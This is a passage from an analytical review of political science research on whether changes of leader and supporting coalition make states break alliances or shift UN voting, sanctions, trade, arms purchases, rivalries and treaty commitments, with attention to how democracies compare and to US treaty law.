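| After a same-coalition turnover | Little change | A fresh start if partners were punishing the old leader |
| Direction of change | Depends on what the new supporters want | Better relations if the old leader had broken a promise |
| Why democracies are more reliable | Shared supporters and executive constraint | Leaders who break promises risk losing office |

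McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, found that trade generally fell after a change of leader where winning coalitions were small. But where trade had already fallen well below its historical level, a change of leader in an autocracy restored it. The recovery fits their theory, though unusually low trade might recover anyway, and a new coalition might have wanted better relations from the start. CHISOLS did not yet exist, so they could not use it to separate coalition changes from other changes of leader.

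Evidence from rivalries is also hard to interpret. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) reported that a rivalry is much more likely to end when one of the rivals has a coalition change. This may not support Leeds and Mattes, because every coalition change also brings a new leader, with whom the other side might be willing to start again. Comparing coalition changes with leader changes that keep the same coalition would help separate the two explanations. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, tested leader changes and coalition changes separately and found that neither had a meaningful effect on arms orders.

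Partners may also hold a country responsible for what its former leader did. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* argues that when a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it afterward. The United Nations University also says that withdrawal damages a state's reputation as a reliable partner. Such damage would count against McGillivray and Smith's theory if it continued under a new leader, but would fit the theory if it ended when the leader responsible left office.

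The most informative cases would be nondemocracies like Jordan, where a leader had angered the country's partners and a successor with the same supporters then took over. If relations usually recovered in such cases without any change in the country's own policy, a change of supporters could not explain the recovery.

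## Evidence from broken military alliances

Military alliances are a good test of the coalition argument because they are written promises that can be hard to keep. In the alliances that Leeds and colleagues studied, nondemocracies were more likely to break an alliance early when their leaders' supporting coalitions changed, but democracies were not.

Leeds and Savun list the continuing burdens of an alliance as joint planning, less freedom to act alone and the possibility of having to choose between joining a war and abandoning an ally. A new leader's supporters may not think the alliance is worth those burdens.

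Iran shows how a change in a leader's supporting coalition can end a military commitment. The shah relied on his court, the army and a business elite with Western ties. The clergy, bazaar merchants and urban poor who brought Ayatollah Khomeini to power in 1979 placed little value on the shah's friendship with the United States. That November, the new government canceled a 1959 defense agreement between the two countries.

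### Comparing revolutions with elections

Iran also replaced a monarchy with an Islamic republic in 1979, so its institutions changed along with the groups behind its leader. The CHISOLS coding rules make this overlap common, because most coalition changes recorded in nondemocracies occur when a regime falls or a personalist ruler loses power to someone he did not choose. In democracies, most occur when the opposition wins an election.

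Comparing the two kinds of state therefore partly means comparing revolutions with elections. Cases in which one dictator overthrows another would be the most useful for separating the effects of a change in supporters from those of a change in institutions, because the supporters may change completely while the institutions hardly change.

The result for democracies also needs care, because governments rarely break alliances. In Leeds and Savun's data, members broke fewer than 3 in 100 alliances in an average year. Suppose researchers observe alliances with one democratic member for a total of 1,000 years, and 1.5 in 100 normally break each year. At the postwar rate, the democracy would have a coalition change in 127 of those years. Those 127 years would normally include about two broken alliances, or about four if a coalition change doubled the risk. That difference could easily arise by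 chance, so a study of this size could miss a doubling of the risk.

In their 2022 book, Leeds and Mattes used records of leaders up to 2018, and alliances still fitted their argument. They now conclude, more modestly than in 2009, that democracies' foreign policies are at least as stable as those of nondemocracies and often more stable. This claim seems safer, and it no longer depends on coalition changes having no effect. The later years may add little evidence about abrogation, since very few alliances formed after 1989 had ended by 2001, which is why Leeds and Savun left them out.

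### What else breaks alliances

Leeds and Savun's results help to compare the effect of coalition changes with the effects of other factors, although their model does not include coalition changes. They used a competing-risks model, which treats each way an alliance can end as a separate risk. For example, an alliance that its members renegotiate in 1950 counts as unbroken until 1950 and then leaves the analysis of violations. The model covers 289 alliances over 3,878 alliance-years. The table converts its coefficients for violation into percentages.

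| Factor | Change in the hazard of violation | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| A member's share of world power has shifted by more than 10% since the alliance began | +154% | Yes |
| A member's political institutions have changed markedly since then | +76% | Yes |
| The outside threat to a member has fallen by more than 30% since then | +37% | No |
| A member forms a new alliance with an outside state that year | +119% | Yes |
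| Each democratic member | −55% | Yes |
| One member is a major power and the other is not | −59% | Yes |
| The agreement also covers non-military cooperation | −62% | Yes |
| The alliance is a treaty that required ratification | −20% | No |
| Each step up a three-level scale of peacetime military coordination | +102% | Yes |

Leeds and Savun describe the 55 percent reduction for democracy as the effect of going from no democratic members to two. But their variable counts democratic members, so its coefficient of −0.787 implies a 55 percent reduction for each one. For two democracies, the model implies a reduction of about 79 percent.

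Shifts in power and new outside alliances are among the strongest predictors that an alliance will be broken, and both can occur without a change of leader. Anwar Sadat of Egypt signed a 15-year friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971, which obliged the two countries to consult in a crisis. He ended it himself in 1976, as he was moving toward the United States.

Sadat's case also shows why the figure for new alliances is hard to interpret. Leeds and Savun warn that some leaders look for a new ally because they already want to leave the old one. A coalition change could start the same process if the new leader's supporters prefer a different partner. The new alliance would then be a step between the coalition change and the broken promise. A model that controlled for new alliances would therefore understate the effect of the coalition change.

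Leeds and Savun expected close military coordination to protect alliances but found the opposite. They have no firm explanation, but suggest that ambitious agreements may collapse in disputes over how to carry them out. Syria and Libya agreed in 1980 to integrate their armed forces completely, and the plan quickly failed.

### Whether democracies promise less

Democracies might break fewer promises because their promises are easier to keep. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, argued that democratic leaders suffer serious political damage at home when they break an agreement, and so avoid agreements they might have to break. Among alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, those between democracies were more likely to require only consultation in a crisis. When democracies did promise to defend one another, they were more likely to limit the circumstances in which they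 would have to fight.

Britain and France made a promise of the first kind in 1912. Their military staffs planned for a joint war, but their agreement stated that neither country had committed to fight one, so Britain could have stayed out in 1914 without breaking it. The United States made a limited promise in the Southeast Asian defense treaty of 1954. It agreed to fight only against communist aggression, so it did not have to defend Pakistan, another member, against India.

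Cautious promises could also help explain why coalition changes have no visible effect in democracies. A new leader who inherits a duty to consult an ally can fulfill it by holding a meeting, so they have little reason to abrogate the agreement even if their supporters dislike the ally.

I doubt that this explains the whole difference. The finding of Chiba and colleagues is about alliances among democracies, but only 7 percent of the alliances in Leeds and Savun's sample had two democratic members, while 29 percent had one. Chiba and colleagues' argument also assumes that democratic leaders suffer for breaking promises, since otherwise they would have no reason to be so careful about making them. Democracies may therefore still keep the promises they make, but the objection means that those promises are poor evidence of how a democracy would treat a more demanding one.

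Leaders can also design alliances to bind their successors, which Mattes examined in a 2012 article. A leader who values an alliance has a reason to make it hard to leave if they expect to lose office to an opponent who does not value it. This incentive to make stronger promises works against the caution that Chiba and colleagues describe.

Leeds and Savun found that alliances that also covered trade, territory or other non-military matters had a much lower risk of being violated, perhaps because a successor who broke the military promise would risk losing the rest of the agreement. Ratification made no clear difference. But countries that are already friendly may be more willing to cooperate on several issues, and Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of an alliance's design from the circumstances that led to it.

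### Alliances that are never tested

Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, argue that democracies seem more reliable because they cluster in peaceful regions, where states are unlikely to call on their allies and so allies have few occasions to break their commitments. Peace may also help democracy develop, because a country without threatening neighbors has less need for a powerful army and a strong ruler. Using alliance endings from 1920 to 2001, they modeled regime type and threat together and found that reliability depended on threat. Once they accounted for threat, democracies were no more reliable than other states.

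This could be consistent with Leeds and Savun's finding that alliances became more likely to end early when outside threats declined. Leeds and Savun measured how far the threat had fallen since the alliance began, while Nieman and Gibler studied how dangerous the surroundings were. A government might break its promise because a falling threat has removed the reason for the alliance, or because a high threat makes it more likely that the members will have to fight for it. In an earlier draft, Gibler and Nieman (2019) found that alliances meant to deter an attacker were especially unreliable.

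If Nieman and Gibler are right, geography may explain the reliability attributed to democratic institutions, and coalition changes may seem harmless in democracies only because their alliances require so little of the new leader. Their result is less of a problem for the finding that coalition changes are associated with abrogation in nondemocracies, although danger could still cause both. In August 1944, with the Red Army advancing into Romania, King Michael arrested the dictator Ion Antonescu and took the country out of its alliance with Germany. Approaching defeat was a reason for both decisions. That alliance had more than two members, so it falls outside Leeds and colleagues' sample, but approaching defeat could have the same effect on a two-member alliance.

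Democracies that face constant danger and often change governments would provide the best test. South Korea has alternated between conservative and liberal presidents since 1998, and each has kept the alliance with the United States. This supports the view that democracies can honor demanding commitments after a coalition change. But the threat from North Korea makes the alliance far more valuable to South Korea, so almost any government there might have kept it.

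### Keeping an alliance and fighting for an ally

Gartzke and Gleditsch measured reliability by whether allies intervened when war came, rather than by how long alliances lasted, and found democracies less reliable. Their explanation resembles the coalition argument. Organized groups have more influence over policy than ordinary citizens, and regular changes of government alter which groups benefit.

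States of all kinds often break their alliance commitments in war. Earlier research had found that states honored these commitments in about 75 percent of wars. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found a rate of 50 percent in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*.

Democracies can be worse at fighting for their allies and still break fewer alliances if war tests fewer of their alliances. Suppose, for illustration, that democracies and nondemocracies have 100 alliances each. War tests 5 of the democracies' alliances, and they honor 2. It tests 20 of the nondemocracies' alliances, and they honor 12. The democracies have honored 40 percent of their tested alliances and the nondemocracies 60 percent, but the democracies have broken 3 alliances and the nondemocracies 8. The two findings are therefore compatible.

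The two measures can also diverge because an ally may stay out of a war without either side ending the alliance. The alliances that face a war are probably less reliable than the rest, because an attacker will usually prefer a victim whose allies seem unlikely to help.

Researchers still disagree about why democracies break fewer alliances. Leeds and Savun attribute this mainly to the penalties that democratic leaders face for breaking a promise, and Nieman and Gibler to the peaceful places where democracies tend to be. The reason may matter to a country choosing an ally only if it expects to be attacked. If it mainly worries that the ally's next government will abandon the alliance in peacetime, the record of abrogation is more relevant, and democracies have done well on that measure.

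### Promises looser than an alliance

In 2004, Spain's new Socialist prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, ordered Spanish troops home from Iraq within days of taking office. His conservative predecessor, José María Aznar, had sent about 1,300 troops there in support of the United States. But Spain stayed in NATO and kept its bilateral defense agreement with the United States, including American use of the bases at Rota and Morón. A study of alliances would therefore have recorded no effect from this coalition change.

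Spain left Iraq after a change of leader, but a new leader was neither necessary nor sufficient for withdrawal, even where a democracy could leave easily. According to *Paths towards coalition defection*, a change of leader led democracies to withdraw early only when the new leader was on the left and no election was approaching. Many governments withdrew under the leader who had sent the troops, and casualties mattered more than earlier researchers had assumed.

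Alliances often have legal and legislative protections that informal commitments lack. Mattes thinks Congress helped keep the United States in NATO during Trump's first term, when large majorities voted to support the alliance. Gartzke and Gleditsch expect democracies to have particular trouble keeping informal commitments and to gain the most from making them formal. This suggests that coalition changes in democracies could damage informal commitments more than alliances.

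A loose promise is easy to abandon, but a new government may leave it in place because it is usually easy to keep. The alliance data cannot show whether the ease of leaving a promise or the ease of keeping it matters more, though this probably depends on whether anyone in the new coalition objects to the promise.

Those data can also miss alliances that are downgraded but not ended. New Zealand's Labour Party replaced a conservative government in 1984 and barred ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. The United States would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, and in 1986 it suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand under the treaty the two countries shared with Australia. Neither government withdrew from the treaty, but their alliance had lost most of its content after a coalition change in a stable democracy.

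## Evidence from UN votes, sanctions, trade, arms sales and treaty exits

Many countries have few alliances, so studying only alliances leaves out much of the world's foreign policy. Mattes explained that she and Leeds also studied trade and UN General Assembly votes because every state trades and votes, while mainly powerful states form alliances and impose sanctions.

These tests measure changes in foreign policy in general more than broken promises. A country usually breaks no commitment when it changes its vote on a resolution or imports less from a partner. Frequent changes of this kind may still be a warning to partners, but they are only indirect evidence of whether a government keeps its word.

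### Voting in the United Nations

The General Assembly votes on dozens of resolutions each year, and researchers use these votes to estimate where each country stands relative to the others. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, measured how far each country's position moved from one year to the next. Their data cover 7,049 country-years in 165 countries between 1946 and 2008.

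The outcome is the logarithm of this movement, so the coefficients convert into percentages as they do for alliances. In the model without control variables, a coalition change was associated with about 38 percent more movement in nondemocracies (coefficient 0.323) and about 7 percent more in democracies (0.067), though the figure for democracies is not statistically significant. A nondemocracy that would otherwise have moved 0.10 on the scale would move about 0.14.

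Nicaragua's voting moved much further than that. The Somoza family had been among the United States' most dependable supporters at the UN. In January 1980, six months after the Sandinistas overthrew them, Nicaragua abstained when the General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union had just invaded. Canada's smaller shift is more typical of democracies. Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006 and sided with Israel more often than the Liberals had, but the last Liberal government had already begun to move that way. Canada's votes on most other subjects changed little.

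By these estimates, a coalition change adds about five and a half times as much movement to a nondemocracy's UN voting as to a democracy's. Democracies have coalition changes about 2.7 times as often, so over the long run these changes would still move nondemocracies' voting about twice as much. The estimate for democracies is imprecise, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower.

The measure records how far a country moved but not in which direction, so it cannot show whether a new government moved toward what its supporters wanted, as the coalition argument predicts. Without control variables, the model also cannot separate the effect of a coalition change from the effects of other events in the same year. For instance, the end of the Cold War brought down several communist governments and also changed what the General Assembly debated.

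Bryan Rooney and a co-author later asked whether outside conditions prevent new leaders from changing how their countries vote at the UN. According to Old Dominion University, they found that leader turnover had consistent effects on voting across a wide range of international conditions. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on one unusual period, although their finding is about new leaders in general, not coalition changes specifically.

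### Coalition change and ordinary turnover

To conclude that UN votes shift because of coalition changes rather than leader turnover itself, researchers have to show that votes shift more after a coalition change than after a turnover that keeps the same coalition. Showing that votes shift more than in years when the leader stays is not enough.

Mattes and colleagues made this comparison and found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of turnover across all countries (*p* = .152). If both kinds had the same effect, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about 15 percent of the time, and the usual limit is 5 percent. In nondemocracies, the difference is statistically significant, with a *p*-value just under that limit (*p* = .043).

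The mix of countries probably explains much of the weak result in the full sample. In the CHISOLS data, 346 of the 543 coalition changes between 1946 and 2008 (about 64 percent) were in democracies, where the estimated effect is close to zero. Weighting the two coefficients by these shares gives an average of about 0.16, or 17 percent more movement. A 17 percent effect is much harder than a 38 percent effect to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary turnover.

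In nondemocracies, UN voting tends to shift more when a new leader relies on new supporters than when a new leader keeps the predecessor's supporters. In democracies, the data do not show that a change in coalition affects UN voting. The claim that coalition changes, rather than leader turnover, shift UN voting is therefore too broad.

Even the result for nondemocracies is not very strong, since reclassifying a few cases could raise the *p*-value from .043 to above .05. But CHISOLS misses some changes of faction, which probably makes the difference look smaller than it is.

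### Sanctions and the United States

Leeds and Mattes found that sanctions also fit their argument. They studied whether a country ended a sanction it had threatened or imposed. A new leader might end one because the new coalition includes exporters who want to sell to the target, or because the coalition has no quarrel with the target's government.

Mattes said that when the data include the United States, sanctions policy changes little after a coalition change, because US sanctions policy is very stable. When she and Leeds excluded the United States, coalition changes made a shift in sanctions policy more likely.

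There is a reasonable case for leaving out the United States, although excluding the country that fits worst is usually a bad sign. The United States has imposed far more sanctions than any other country and can dominate an average meant to describe the rest. But governments worried about sanctions are often worried about American ones, and for them the result that includes the United States may be more useful. The United States was also a democracy throughout the period, so some of the evidence that democracies are steady comes from it. It would be risky to assume that other democracies have been equally steady with their sanctions.

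The American embargo on Cuba shows why American sanctions last and how they can change without ending. John F. Kennedy imposed the embargo in 1962, and by 2018 it had remained in place through seven changes of party in the White House. Since 1996, a law has barred presidents from lifting it on their own unless Cuba meets conditions that Congress set. Obama still loosened the restrictions on travel and banking, and Trump tightened them again. A record of when sanctions ended would not show either change, though both probably affected many Cuban businesses.

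A sanction can also end because the target gives in, regardless of who governs the country that imposed it. Coalition change probably explains the end of long-running sanctions better than the end of short ones, because two sides that can settle a dispute by bargaining usually do so early. After ten years, a change of government may be the most likely reason for a new policy.

### Why trade is different

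Trade is the clearest exception to the idea that democracies are steadier than nondemocracies. Leeds and Mattes studied imports between pairs of countries and found that a coalition change made a shift in imports more likely in both.

Mattes said the four fields were chosen to differ in how sharply the issue divides society, how much control the leader has and how far international law limits a change. Leaders' freedom of action cannot fully explain the finding on trade, since leaders are at least as free over UN votes, which hardly shift in democracies. Trade stands out more because particular industries and regions gain or lose from it. Steelworkers, for example, know whether a tariff protects their mill.

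This weakens one reason for expecting democracies to be steady. Two democratic leaders may each need about half of the voters, but one may rely on farmers who export and the other on manufacturers who compete with imports. Many voters may then support both leaders, but not the voters who care most about trade. When the overlap includes those people, trade policy should last longer, as it did when Trump and Biden both sought blue-collar votes.

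Leaders in some democracies also have unusual freedom over tariffs. The US Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, but Congress has delegated much of it. In 2018, Trump used a 1962 law to put tariffs on imported steel and aluminum on grounds of national security, without needing a new vote in Congress. Congress had helped keep American sanctions on Russia in place, but it hardly restrained him on these tariffs.

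Imports depend on the decisions of firms and consumers as well as governments, so recessions may explain part of the link between coalition changes and trade. A recession reduces imports and also helps to throw governing parties out of office. Obama's election was a coalition change, and American imports of goods fell by about a quarter in 2009, his first year as president, but the financial crisis caused that fall and probably helped him win. Voters in a democracy can punish a government for a recession more easily than people living under a dictator can, so this problem could make trade in democracies look more sensitive to coalition changes than it is. Controlling for economic growth should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

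The exception may not extend to legal promises about trade. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader in an autocracy greatly increased the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where one member can accuse another of breaking trade rules both have accepted. They found no such increase in democracies, where a change of leader may have reduced the rate of disputes.

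Their explanation, like Leeds and Mattes's, is that a new leader represents different domestic interests. A leader with a narrow coalition might protect one favored industry from imports. A democratic leader's coalition is more likely to include firms that buy those imports and exporters who fear retaliation, and both would resist the protection.

Rosendorff and Smith used data from Leeds and Mattes, but this result concerns leader turnover, so it does not isolate coalition change. A WTO dispute is also only an accusation, and countries choose whom to accuse. Still, it is closer to a broken promise than a fall in imports is, and on this measure democracies again look steadier.

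McGillivray and Smith found in earlier work that trade fell after a change of leader where winning coalitions were small. This seems to contradict Leeds and Mattes. Part of the difference may be that McGillivray and Smith counted every new leader, which would dilute any effect of coalition changes on democracies' trade.

### Arms orders

A country that buys fighter jets from another usually depends on the seller for spare parts and training for decades. If new coalitions reorient foreign policy, a country should order less from its existing suppliers when a new coalition takes power. Mehrl tested this with data from 1950 to 2022 on major conventional weapons.

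Each observation is a supplier and a recipient in one year, included only if the recipient had ordered weapons from that supplier in a recent five-year period. In 2022, for example, Myanmar had 11 such suppliers out of a possible 188. The outcome is whether the recipient placed at least one new order with the supplier that year. Mehrl compared each pair with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything constant about the two countries, such as the distance between them.

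Four of the eight main models covered all changes of leader, and the effect was not significant in any of them. The other four covered coalition changes, and the effect was significant in only one, where the probability of an order fell by 1.5 percentage points. At that rate, a supplier that would otherwise receive an order in 25 years out of 100 would receive one in about 23 or 24. Mehrl considered this difference negligible.

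The results also did not differ between regimes as expected. Mehrl ran 16 further models that separated autocracies, or highly personalized autocracies, from other states. Each model gives two estimates, so about one or two of the 32 should appear significant by chance. Four were significant, all barely, and none was for autocracies or highly personalized autocracies. Restricting the analysis to a country's largest suppliers made no real difference.

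Mehrl suggests that suppliers may keep selling arms to maintain their influence over a country with a new government. China, for instance, kept supplying weapons to Myanmar after the army seized power in 2021. Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea and Vietnam had supplied Myanmar in the five years before the coup, but there is no record of any of them doing so in the years just after it. These opposite responses may partly cancel out in an average.

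An arms order needs the consent of both sides, so it is an imperfect test of how a new leader treats an existing commitment. The buyer's army may also want the same equipment whoever is in power. The finding still limits the coalition argument, because weapons are an important part of foreign policy and the study covers over seventy years. It suggests that even a politically sensitive relationship can stay much the same under a new coalition.

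### Rivalries and disputes

The strongest result outside alliances may be that rivalries are much more likely to end after a coalition change. This finding also helps distinguish the effect of new supporters from that of new institutions, which the alliance evidence does not separate.

Earlier researchers had used regime changes as a proxy for changes in the ruling group. In *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, Rooney argued that this was a poor proxy and measured the two separately. He found that each had its own effect on whether a rivalry ended, so new institutions don't fully explain the effect of new supporters, at least for rivalries. The result does not show whether the effect of new supporters is weaker in democracies.

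The 2018 peace between Ethiopia and Eritrea shows how much can depend on how coalition changes are coded. Abiy Ahmed became Ethiopia's prime minister that April and ended a twenty-year conflict with Eritrea in July. He came from the same ruling front as his predecessor, so coding by ruling party would show no coalition change. But within the front, Tigrayan leaders who had fought the war with Eritrea had lost much of their power to Oromo politicians like Abiy.

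A coalition change can end a rivalry in the long run and still make it more dangerous at first. *Same as the Old Boss?* examined rivals between 1918 and 2007 and found that disputes were more likely to escalate early on under democratic leaders with no connection to the predecessor's coalition, as expected, but also under autocrats who had inherited the predecessor's supporters. This is almost the reverse of the pattern for alliances and UN votes, where autocrats with new supporters are the main source of change. The coalition argument seems better at predicting whether a government will keep its policies than how it will behave in a confrontation.

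### Leaving organizations, treaties and missions

Withdrawing from an international organization is closer to breaking a commitment than changing a vote is. However, most organizations let members leave with six months' to a year's notice, and a member that gives this notice ends its commitment lawfully rather than breaking it.

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, and found no upward trend. Countries were more likely to leave if their policy preferences had moved away from other members' or if they were losing power relative to others. Populism and nationalism were not systematically linked to withdrawal.

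On one view, withdrawal is mainly a form of bargaining. A country that is losing power will have less leverage later, so it has a reason to threaten to leave now. In 2018, Trump threatened to withdraw the United States from the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail, and dropped the threat after obtaining better terms. By some calculations, countries carry out about 10 percent of such threats.

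These findings are not a test of whether coalition changes lead to exits, and they do not rule it out. A country's preferences may diverge from those of other members when a new coalition takes power. If so, a model that controls for the gap in preferences would understate the coalition's effect.

The record of the United States at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, partly fits the coalition argument. The Trump administration left in 2018, Biden rejoined in 2023, and in 2025 Trump announced another exit, which takes effect at the end of 2026. Each decision reversed the policy of a president from the other party. The earlier exit and return fit the argument less well. Ronald Reagan, a Republican, began the first withdrawal in 1983. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, did not rejoin during his eight years in office, but George W. Bush, another Republican, did in 2003. Von Borzyskowski and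 Vabulas connect that return to reforms at UNESCO and to Bush's search for international support over Iraq.

About half of the countries that withdraw from an organization later return, sometimes because domestic politics has changed. If a new coalition takes a country out, the remaining members may therefore have good reason to make it easy for a later coalition to bring the country back.

Brexit is a harder case for the coalition argument. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds suggested that Brexit and some of Trump's decisions may be exceptions to the steadiness of democracies. The Conservatives held the prime minister's office from before the 2016 referendum until after Britain left the European Union in 2020. Under the party rule, each change of prime minister in that period therefore counts as a turnover within the same coalition, even though Brexit was one of the largest foreign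 policy reversals by a modern democracy. The party did gain voters who supported Brexit and lose voters who opposed it over those years, but much of that shift followed the referendum.

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all left the West African bloc ECOWAS after soldiers overthrew their governments. The coups clearly changed the ruling coalitions and led to the end of a long-standing commitment. However, ECOWAS had suspended all three countries because of the coups, and the new rulers might have stayed if their neighbors had accepted them. It is therefore difficult to say how much the interests of the officers' supporters contributed to the withdrawals.

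Research on other kinds of exit provides less evidence about coalitions. Mehrl includes two further studies among those that link new leaders to broken or abandoned commitments. One is Tobias Böhmelt's *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover* (2019), on environmental treaties. The other is *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations* (2015), by Ulrich Pilster, Böhmelt and Atsushi Tago, in which "coalition" means countries fighting together. Both are framed around leadership turnover, which is broader than coalition change, so they are weak support for claims about supporters in particular. The treaty study is also poor evidence about whether leaders keep the promises they inherit, because ratification is a decision to join a treaty.

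### Results by field

Only the results for alliances and UN votes clearly show both parts of the expected pattern, a visible effect in nondemocracies and little or none in democracies. The table includes the alliance result for comparison.

| Field | Outcome | Change tested | Democracies | Nondemocracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | Early abrogation | Coalition change | No clear effect | More likely |
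| UN votes | Yearly movement in voting position | Coalition change | About 7% more, not significant | About 38% more |
| Sanctions | End of a threatened or imposed sanction | Coalition change | At least as steady as nondemocracies; little change in the United States | Effect appears in the overall data only without the United States |
| Trade | Shift in imports from a partner | Coalition change | More likely | More likely |
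| WTO disputes | Start of a dispute | Any new leader | No increase, perhaps a fall | Much more likely |
| Arms orders | New order from an existing supplier | Both, separately | Very small effect in some models | No clear effect |
| Rivalries | End of the rivalry | Coalition change | Much more likely, all states together | Much more likely, all states together |
| International organizations | Withdrawal | Neither | Not tested | Not tested |

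## Legal form, polarization and the weakening of democratic restraint

Democracies have been steady in their commitments on average, across many countries and about a century, but both of the restraints that Leeds and Mattes credit for this can weaken. A legislature's or court's ability to constrain a leader depends partly on the legal form of the promise. The overlap between two successive coalitions depends on voters whom either party could win, and polarization leaves fewer of them. Much of the evidence on both restraints comes from the United States.

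### What a president can end alone

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, and the next president can revoke it with another order. A political commitment is about as easy to drop, because it creates no legal obligation. Executive agreements are legally binding. Some, known as sole executive agreements, rest only on the president's own constitutional powers. Most are congressional-executive agreements, which Congress authorizes by ordinary majorities, usually through a broad law it passed before the negotiations began.

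| Form | Who approves it | What a president needs to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Another order |
| Political commitment | The president or an agency | An announcement, or simply inaction |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Usually nobody else's consent |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses | Probably nobody else's consent, but only Congress can repeal the laws that put it into effect |
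| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Unsettled in law, though presidents have left several alone |
| NATO membership | Two-thirds of the senators present | Under a 2023 law, two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress |

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but does not mention ending one. When Jimmy Carter decided to end the defense treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Later presidents have left treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with a treaty limiting missile defenses.

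Congress has sometimes tried to slow withdrawals from treaties. A 2019 law required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice that the United States was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the United States left that November. A president therefore needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty but may be able to leave it without a vote.

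### How long treaties and executive agreements last

Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, followed 7,966 American agreements that appeared in the State Department's list of agreements in force between 1982 and 2012. Only 5 percent were treaties, the same share that Malis and Thrall (2025) report for 1989 to 2016. Nyarko estimates that a typical agreement from 1982 had a 15 percent chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. Treaties still lasted longer after he controlled for the partner country, the subject, the signing president and that president's support in the Senate.

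An agreement leaves the list whether a government breaks it, replaces it or lets it expire on schedule. Koremenos (2019) pointed out that Nyarko uses time on the list as a proxy for durability. This measure has the same weakness as judging alliances by how long they last. If presidents choose executive agreements for five-year projects and treaties for permanent arrangements, treaties will last longer even if nobody breaks either. Leeds and Savun measured violation directly and found that ratification made no clear difference.

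Nyarko suggests that treaties last longer than executive agreements because a president who works to win two-thirds of the Senate must be serious about the promise. If so, the difference should be greatest when the president has little support there. It was slightly greater in that case. Treaties had a 73 percent lower hazard of ending under presidents with weak Senate support, compared with 69 percent under presidents with strong support. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because every president in the period needed votes from the other party to pass a treaty.

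Treaties may last because they need votes from both parties. A treaty that satisfied many senators from each party is less likely to offend the next president's supporters. If so, the Senate vote would show that the two coalitions already agreed on the issue, more than it would constrain a later president from leaving. A president could not make a divisive agreement last by submitting it as a treaty, because the Senate would reject it.

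### The move to nonbinding agreements

Presidents now send the Senate few treaties. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2023) puts the average at about 23 a year under Bill Clinton, 12 under George W. Bush and 5 under Obama. Trump sent five in his first three and a half years. Executive agreements also fell, from 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. Secretary of State John Kerry told a congressional committee in 2015 that the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

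Agreements without legal force have partly taken their place. Bradley and colleagues collected more than 3,000 of them from public documents, freedom of information requests to over twenty agencies, and lawsuits against three departments. The yearly number grew gradually after 1989 and faster from the late 2000s. By 2016 it was beginning to overtake the number of binding agreements.

Older records are harder to find, which would exaggerate the growth, but nearly all the officials interviewed said their agencies were relying more on nonbinding agreements. The true total is probably much higher. The Defense Department alone identified 6,000 documents that might qualify and had released only several hundred. Other countries report a similar trend. In Mexico, about 70 percent of the agreements that reach the foreign ministry for review are nonbinding.

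Bradley and colleagues argue that nonbinding agreements are generally easier to leave, because no law prevents it and the damage to a country's reputation often seems smaller. But most give a new coalition little reason to leave. One, for example, commits American and Canadian agencies to cooperate against alcohol and tobacco smuggling. If either side loses interest, the other can also stop without having lost much.

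Legal form probably matters most for the few agreements that an important group in the next president's coalition opposes, and these are also the least likely to get through the Senate. The Obama administration made two of its most disputed promises nonbinding: the Iran deal and its emissions target under the Paris climate agreement. The administration could make these promises, and the next president could abandon them, without a vote in Congress.

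### How polarization rewards undoing a rival's work

Mattes said that she and Leeds were concerned about whether democracies would remain as steady as they had been up to 2018. She said polarization could make them less steady, as could democratic backsliding, in which a government excludes some voters and weakens the institutions that constrain it. Beyond the loss of voters in the middle, she was particularly worried about leaders who undo the other side's work for its own sake, since this could produce changes that serve no group's interests.

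Reversal for its own sake goes beyond the original coalition argument, because even a commitment that nobody in the new coalition objects to may be at risk if its members dislike the president who signed it.

*Polarization and International Politics*, by the political scientist Rachel Myrick (2025), makes the fullest case that polarization threatens democracies' foreign policy. The book starts from three advantages that researchers attribute to democracies, which Myrick calls stability, credibility and reliability: democracies keep their policies fairly stable when leaders change, can convince adversaries that their threats are serious, and keep their promises to allies. All three depend on voters and other politicians being able to hold the leader to account.

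In Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026), Myrick explained how polarization can undermine each one. Stability has rested on a tacit agreement to keep parts of foreign policy out of partisan competition, which benefits both parties because each knows it will eventually lose office. That agreement weakens when a candidate can win support by promising to undo what the other party achieved.

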